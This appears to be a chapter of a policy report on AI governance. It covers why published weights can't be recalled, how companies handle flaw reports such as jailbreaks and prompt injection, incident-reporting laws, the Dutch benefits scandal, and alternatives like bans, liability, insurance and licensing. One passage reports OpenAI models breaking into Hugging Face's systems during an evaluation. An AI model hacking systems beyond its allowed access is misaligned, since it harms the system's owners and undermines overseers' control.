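### Why a developer can't recall released weights

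A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do what OpenAI did. It can release a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one will keep it unless they choose to replace it. Many will also have adapted it for their own products and would have to repeat that work on the new version.

Old copies of Log4j are also hard to remove, but their owners want them gone because the vulnerability puts their own computers at risk. The owner of a faulty AI model may have no such reason to fix it. An employer whose hiring tool rejects too many women bears little of the harm, and a fraudster whose model writes fake bank emails has good reason not to install a version that refuses. Even well-meaning owners can be slow to update, as the British police were with their Cognitec face recognition software.

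A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has more reason to find faults before release than one that hosts the model on its own computers. A safety problem that takes a week to show up may do a week's harm in a hosted model, but in a published model it may do harm for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### Which reports AI companies accept

Researchers who find a fault in an AI system often can't report it to anyone. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. About 40% ran bug bounties. Only 48 of the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies, and they disagreed about which ones to accept:

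| Problem | Times policies accept it | Times policies exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

Companies tend to accept reports of problems that threaten their property or other customers' data. An attacker's involvement isn't enough, since most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them even though a jailbreak has an attacker. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one might be impossible.

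Some of the companies also turned reports away on the grounds that the behaviour was normal for a language model, had no measurable effect on security, or couldn't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI said that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". These are fair reasons for not paying a bounty, since a company could go on paying for new jailbreaks forever, but weaker reasons for refusing to hear about a problem. A developer can deal with an intermittent fault by measuring how often it occurs, and users may want to know about an unfixable fault so they can avoid relying on the model for that task.

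### Proposals to cover every flaw

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that developers should accept reports of any flaw, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. It proposes a standard form for reports, legal protection for the people who submit them, and a way to share each report with everyone affected. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and companies seldom warn their competitors.

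Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build such a system, the following year. They had compared 12 existing ways to report AI problems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and only three let people stay anonymous. FLARE-AI requires six fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. Early in the form, people state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Someone reporting the biased salary advice would answer no to the second question, skip the questions about attackers, and still be able to file the report.

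Researchers also need legal protection. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The company also has to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, which is easier if the rules say what testers may do and how soon they must report.

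There are several objections to collecting reports of every flaw:

- Too many reports. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that people might submit the same jailbreak hundreds of times with slightly different wording. Software can group similar reports, but someone still has to read the rest.
- Help for attackers. A central store of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing. FLARE-AI avoids keeping one by leaving the reports with the people who write them and those they choose to send them to.
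- Illegal evidence. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime even for someone who wants to report the model that made them. FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities.
- Disputes about what is a flaw. One person may report as political bias an answer that another thinks is correct.

Disputes over reported faults are the hardest problem to resolve. A working attack can prove a software company wrong when it denies a vulnerability, but an AI developer accused of bias can say that the examples are unrepresentative, and may be the only one with the data to check. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose an independent panel to hear appeals. The developer would publish a statement of its model's purpose and limits, and the panel would decide whether the reported behaviour contradicted it. The panel could examine commercially sensitive evidence in private.

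The statement would give the panel something definite to judge against, but the developer would write it. A developer that promised "no demographic bias" would invite more complaints than one that promised nothing, so a cautious developer might promise very little. The EU's draft standard on bias has a similar weakness, because it relies partly on the company's own specification. Cattell and colleagues would widen the statement to cover any use that becomes common, even if the developer didn't intend it, but someone would still have to decide how much bias to tolerate in that use.

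A voluntary system also does nothing about companies that do not want to find faults. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warned that organisations without established disclosure rules may avoid looking for vulnerabilities in their AI systems, much as some New York employers avoided bias audits.

### Incident reporting laws

Governments have begun to require reports after serious harm. Breach-notification laws did this for stolen personal data, but the new AI laws cover a wider range of events and mostly require companies to tell the authorities instead of the victims. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

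| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main events to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights or after loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
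| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act could cover a hiring tool that discriminates, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. But the provider can report only the bias it discovers. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most duties for these until December 2027 or later. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models.

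California's law applies to developers of the most advanced models, whatever the models are used for, and does not cover biased hiring. It also does not require a developer to report the theft of its model weights unless the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident.

California's AI safety law faced its first big test when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the law's clause on deceptive models excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. In September the governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two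 years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Neither law requires companies to report near misses in general. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries routinely collect near-miss reports, and that AI has no widely used system for doing so. These reports are useful because they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. But a chatbot that makes millions of small mistakes a day could generate more reports than a regulator can handle, unless the law specified which mistakes to report.

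### Public databases and a draft standard

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that volunteers still do most of the work of recording AI incidents, and it recommends that the EU extend Article 73 of the AI Act to incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, relies mainly on news stories in English, so it records car crashes and celebrity deepfakes well but often misses harms that no journalist has noticed. Its totals can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because they also rise when volunteers submit more stories.

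Companies can't rely on their own monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would let people report harms they suffer.

Reports are hard to compare because each database and regulator collects different information. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would standardize what a report contains. It builds on a list of 29 items from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the working draft has 36, according to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The draft covers near misses and includes detailed questions about the harm. Garris, who edits the draft, gives October 2027 as the target date. The draft doesn't specify which incidents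 to report, who should report them or to whom, so lawmakers will have to decide.

NIST, the American standards agency, is dividing the subject differently. Its *AI Incident Management* describes one project on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on malfunctions and misuse such as fraud. The first will update existing security guidance. The second will concentrate on national security and public safety, which suggests that biased hiring tools will get little attention in either.

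### Whether reports lead to repairs

There is good evidence that publicity speeds up software repairs. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues, which Longpre and colleagues cite, found that once a vulnerability became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Both the vendor and its customers know that attackers can now read about the problem.

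The evidence for AI is much thinner. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a report that editors had marked as a response. Most of those reports were reactions from victims, politicians and others, or quotations that journalists had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none described what the company would do differently. Some companies may have fixed the faults without saying so, but then nobody else could learn from the repair. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk unless someone analyses them and acts on the results.

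The best evidence that faults in AI can be found and repaired after release comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publication, as security researchers do. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

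Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. Amazon's product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time, and Kairos's did so 23% of the time. This is what one would expect if the publicity had pushed the companies in the first study to act, but without earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, we cannot tell whether they had improved too.

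## Choosing other instruments when standards do not fit

IBM, Microsoft and Megvii improved their software after outsiders measured its errors on darker-skinned women. But better software would have spared only some of the victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because officials did much of the damage after the software had run.

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the tax authority adopted in 2013 to choose which applications to check. The authority built the model from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority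 automatically approved low-scoring applications. A civil servant examined those with the highest scores, and the authority stopped the family's payments in the meantime.

The authority ordered many of the roughly 26,000 wrongly accused families to repay tens of thousands of euros at once, and some parents lost their jobs or homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The accusations go back to 2005, eight years before the authority adopted the model, so the model can't have caused all of them, and Amnesty doesn't attribute every harm to it.

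### What a technical standard could have prevented

A standard could have dealt with the use of citizenship in the scores. An auditor could have found it by reading the list of risk factors, or by comparing false alarms among Dutch and foreign citizens. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept because citizenship affected the score.

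But staff also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A standard for the model would not have covered that investigation.

A limit on false alarms would have been harder to set. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that about 90% of the cases officials opened because of a Danish welfare algorithm turned out not to be fraud. The algorithm used nationality to help guess who had secretly moved abroad. That error rate may be tolerable if opening a case means that an official quietly checks an address, but not if it means that a family's payments stop. The Dutch authority could have avoided a lot of harm by paying families until a civil servant found a real problem. That is a rule about benefits, and it would have helped just as much if staff had picked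 applications at random.

The civil servants who reviewed applications saw a high score but not the reasons for it. A standard could have required the software to display those reasons, but it could not have made officials explain themselves to parents, who often got no answer when they asked what was wrong with their papers. Parents needed an enforceable right to an explanation.

The rules on recovering money were the most destructive. The authority could reclaim the whole subsidy over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. Suppose two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and pay €100 of their own share late. A low-income family with a 96% subsidy would owe €14,400, while a high-income family with a 33.3% subsidy would owe about €5,000. If the authority had labelled someone a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, it automatically assumed intent or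 gross negligence. Neither family could have repaid in instalments if it had been labelled this way.

More accurate software might have made this worse. The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, and a missing signature counted as an inaccuracy, so a perfect model would have identified every family that had forgotten to sign.

Parents could go to court, but for years that didn't help them. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, didn't begin to consider whether repayments were proportionate until 2019. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law had never required the tax office to demand such repayments or the courts to approve them. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion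 on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) reports that the Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, found that the failings involved all branches of government.

The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. That pressure gives an agency a reason to misuse even a good model, so the best decision may have been not to use one. The same doubt has since arisen about other Dutch systems. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes a fraud detection system that discriminated against students, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

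### Four alternatives

Governments have at least four other instruments for harms like these, and each depends on different conditions:

| Instrument | Current example | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The EU's ban on AI tools for making intimate images without consent | A use that hardly anyone defends, and a way to find offenders |
| Duties and appeal rights | The US law on removing such images from websites | A victim who knows about the harm, and someone with the power to stop or reverse it |
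| Liability | US states' lawsuits against OpenAI | Proof of what caused the harm, and a defendant who can pay |
| Licensing | US government access to models before release | A test that predicts serious harm, expert staff, and published grounds for refusal |

A law isn't necessarily clearer than the standard it replaces. Canada's AI bill of 2022 left the details of terms such as "high-impact" to later regulations. As Just Security recounts, critics objected that they couldn't judge rules nobody had written yet, and the bill died in 2025.

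### Banning a use

A ban suits apps that undress women in photographs better than a performance standard does, because a more convincing app would do more harm. The EU has added a ban on AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images to its AI Act, and the ban applies from December 2026. It didn't have to wait for a committee to write standards, unlike the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which start at least a year later.

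A ban on a use may still need a standard for products that have other uses. An app advertised as a way to undress people in pictures is easy to classify. A general image generator is harder, because some users may get such pictures even if its developer forbids them. To judge whether the developer has tried hard enough to prevent this, a regulator needs a test, such as how many of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a limit on how many may succeed.

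Enforcement is harder still because some people run image models on their own computers, where regulators can't see what they make, and a ban can't recall the copies they have already downloaded. But a ban can remove the apps that make this abuse easy for people with no technical skill.

Amnesty wants a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud or crime. An auditor could check most of that by reading the model's list of inputs. Amnesty also wants to ban proxies, facts that indirectly reveal nationality, such as a postcode in a neighbourhood where many immigrants live. Almost any fact about a person could be a weak proxy, so a regulator would need to say how strong the connection must be for the ban to apply.

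Bans suit hiring tools and medical software less well because they would prevent the benefits along with the harm. Many people defend these uses and could benefit from fair versions of them.

### Duties to act and rights to appeal

The United States deals with the same images partly through a duty on platforms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers both real intimate images and AI-made fakes. It punishes people who knowingly publish them without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice.

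This duty works without anyone testing an AI model. It also doesn't rely on software to determine whether the woman in a picture agreed to its publication, which a detector can't tell from the picture. A paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which studies free speech and technology, argues that victims themselves should set the standard for removal. But a dishonest complaint can look just like an honest one. A platform with two days to decide may find it safer to delete a lawful picture than to investigate, so people whose pictures disappear need a way to object.

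A duty that begins only when someone complains does little for people who don't know they have been harmed. A woman can recognise her own face in a fake picture, but a rejected job applicant seldom knows what the software did.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, might also have helped the Dutch families. Since 2018 it has restricted important decisions that a machine makes alone, and it often lets people demand human review. However, the Dutch system already had a human reviewer, so a government could argue that the rule did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

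For appeal rights to work, a judge or official must also be willing to overrule the original decision. Dutch parents could appeal to judges for years before the judges considered whether it was fair to reclaim their entire childcare benefit.

### Suing the developer

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies. Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other cases. According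 to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), these include the suits that seven families filed against AI developers in November 2025, which are some of the earliest tests of such liability.

The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public about safety than to prove that its chatbot harmed people. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, much as the FTC has done with companies that promised good security. A family suing over a suicide has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, even though illness or events at home may also have contributed. Saved conversations give the family evidence, which rejected job applicants rarely have.

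The court also has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and standards can help. Mueller and Yoo (2025) explain in *Taking Standards Seriously* that following a widely accepted technical standard can count as evidence that a company acted reasonably, but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a standard required developers to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users over several hours of conversation. A developer that had run the test and fixed what it found would have a better defence than one that had tested only responses to single questions.

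American courts have long held that a company can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost two barges in a storm they might have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following a weak AI standard might therefore not protect companies from liability, which gives them some reason to want a better one.

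Liability doesn't suit every kind of harm. A biased hiring tool may harm each applicant too little to justify a lawsuit, unless many can sue together or a public official sues for them. At the other extreme, Noema points out that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer long before the victims received compensation. Some governments are also moving away from liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press notes that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, California state senator Scott Wiener followed a vetoed bill centred on liability with SB 53, which concentrates on transparency.

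### Why insurers may not make AI safer

Supporters of liability hope that insurers will reward careful AI developers with cheaper cover. Officials once hoped that insurers would reward good computer security in the same way, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect the approach to fail for AI for much the same reasons it failed there.

An insurer has to estimate how often harm will occur, but companies mostly report AI harms voluntarily and have good reasons to hide them. AI systems also change so quickly that past claims are of little use for predicting new ones. CSIS reports that insurers often can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. It also cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can insure a risk, and struggled with five more.

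Many companies build on the same few models. If one of those models develops a serious fault, an insurer could face claims from a large share of its customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to exclude some AI risks or limit how much cover they sell. The remaining cover may be spread across general liability, cyber and professional policies, so no single team of underwriters learns much about AI.

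AI insurance has one advantage over cyber insurance, which is that accidents are in principle easier to predict than attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this helps with narrow tools that have been in use for some time, and a few insurers already guarantee the performance of such tools. An insurer could probably price the risk that a scanner misses tumours, because a hospital can count the missed ones. It would find it much harder to price the risks of a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes.

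Insurers might also make simple security measures a condition of cover, as they did with multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. Requiring such controls would make break-ins harder, but it would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a delusion.

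Some people in the industry are more hopeful. In a response to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an insurance start-up describes several young companies that want to help insurers price AI risk. The writer has a commercial interest in the idea but also asks whether outside checks could become box-ticking.

AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds for extreme risks. Investors in such a bond earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money and it pays for the damage. In theory, investors would demand more interest from a reckless developer, but they have no better way than insurers to find out which developers are reckless.

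Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that apply before harm occurs, but they admit that regulators will face many of the same problems. Regulators do have one advantage over an insurer trying to win customers, because they can demand information from every company.

### Checking models before release

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. However, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government is in practice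 licensing models.

Licensing is most useful against harm that nobody can reverse. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, fixing it a week after release may be too late. A government can also test such a model with classified knowledge that a private laboratory lacks.

A company that applies to sell a new drug knows roughly what trials it must run and can challenge a refusal. AI developers have less guidance. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So outsiders can't tell what would lead officials to block a model, or whether they treat competitors equally. The government also needs staff who can judge the models, and its own AI standards centre had no permanent leader that month.

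Licensing still requires a good test. If officials can't tell whether a model is hiding harmful aims, a 30-day examination may only delay its release. They can be more confident about abilities they can measure, such as breaking into a protected network.

An examination before release comes too early to address biased decisions, because no employer or benefits office has yet decided how to use the model, what data to give it or what will happen to the people it selects. An official could have examined the Dutch risk model for a month without learning anything about the repayment rules.

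### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo think that private standards are the best option available for governing AI, though not an ideal one. They warn against rejecting standards because they fall short of a perfect system that nobody can build. The fair comparison, they argue, is with government regulation as it exists, and they think standards have four main advantages:

- Experimentation. Companies can try rival standards and keep the ones that work, whereas everyone has to follow a flawed government rule until officials change it. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, for example, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range.
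- Expertise. Companies know most about their own systems, and governments can't easily hire people who know as much. New graduates with doctorates in AI can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry.
- Speed. The EU had to rewrite its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. California's vetoed bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly matched leading models with far less computing.
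- Global reach. A company can build one product to an international standard, whereas each country's laws stop at its borders.

They also accept that standards can come too early. In the late 1980s many governments backed an elaborate set of internet standards that ISO had planned in advance. It lost to simpler protocols that engineers had already shown to work.

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard on bias may not help a company's profits, at least in the short term. They argue that companies will still adopt standards to avoid stricter regulation, protect their reputations, and reduce the risk of losing lawsuits under existing discrimination and negligence laws.

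That reply depends on how credible the threat is. The Justice Department now argues that the main legal theory against accidental discrimination is unconstitutional, and Colorado has repealed its requirement to prevent such discrimination, so employers have less to fear than when Mueller and Yoo wrote. Reputation is also a weak incentive when the public can't see who complies, as with New York's bias audits. The threat is more credible for companies whose chatbots harm children, because several states have already sued.

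Another objection is that large companies will control the committees. Mueller and Yoo answer that well-funded companies influence legislators and regulators too, and that chip makers, cloud providers and developers often want different things. They also suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group, because if civil society groups hold 15% of the seats, a committee can declare a consensus while most of them object. They criticise ISO and its partner body, the IEC, for admitting people only through national bodies and for charging 199 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

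Competing companies check each other on some questions. A cloud provider, for example, may resist a standard that favours a chip maker. But all of them benefit from a lenient limit on bias, and none of them is harmed by it as a rejected applicant would be. In her doctoral thesis on AI standards, Mélanie Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard moral choices by keeping their standards general, so the standards resemble the vague ethics charters they were meant to make precise.

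Evidence from Europe also counts against the claim about speed. Mueller and Yoo present the AI Act as an example of slow government regulation, but private standards bodies helped to delay it by missing their deadlines. Those bodies had some excuse, because European harmonised standards have legal effects and need wider agreement than purely voluntary ones.

Their argument is strongest where companies need to cooperate and broadly agree on the goal. One of their examples is a common format for reporting flaws to developers and to everyone who uses the same model. This would save time for the companies that receive the reports, and nobody loses much whichever format is chosen. The argument is weaker when one group pays for the precaution and another is harmed without it.

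### Looking at the organisation around the model

Besides objecting to who writes the standards, the Knight Institute paper argues that AI governance focuses too much on testing and adjusting models, when harm usually comes from how a model, an organisation and the people in it interact. The paper compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, even though crumbling infrastructure and neglected public services had also contributed to the deaths.

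The paper recommends starting with a harm and working backwards to everything that contributes to it. For the Dutch families, an investigator would start with an eviction and find the demand for immediate repayment, then the fraud label, then the suspended benefit, and only then the model. At each step, the investigator can ask who could most easily have prevented the harm, which in this case was often a minister or a judge.

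The paper argues that a company is seldom the best judge of its own risks. It takes four qualities of a good judge from earlier research on regulation: independence, expertise, the capacity to act, and the ability to represent the people affected. No single body has all four. For example, the people who assemble training data can filter out intimate images before any developer uses the data, but charities that work with victims know better which images to remove. An American centre for missing and exploited children already shares digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which many companies use to find and delete copies, so a decision made by independent experts is applied widely through a shared technical system.

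Working back from the harm is well suited to benefits, hiring and policing, where an organisation decides how a score affects someone. It is less practical against a fraudster using a downloaded model, because there is no organisation to reform. It also does little to prevent the theft of model weights, whereas a developer can protect everyone by securing one file. According to the paper, model tests are still necessary, and changes to training data may work well against some harms from published models.

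The paper's approach is also expensive. A regulator can examine the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, but thousands of employers and public agencies use those models. The paper proposes that each organisation concentrate on the risks of its own use, with help from publicly funded outsiders. Without that funding, outsiders might not have time to read even a thorough description of an agency's procedures.
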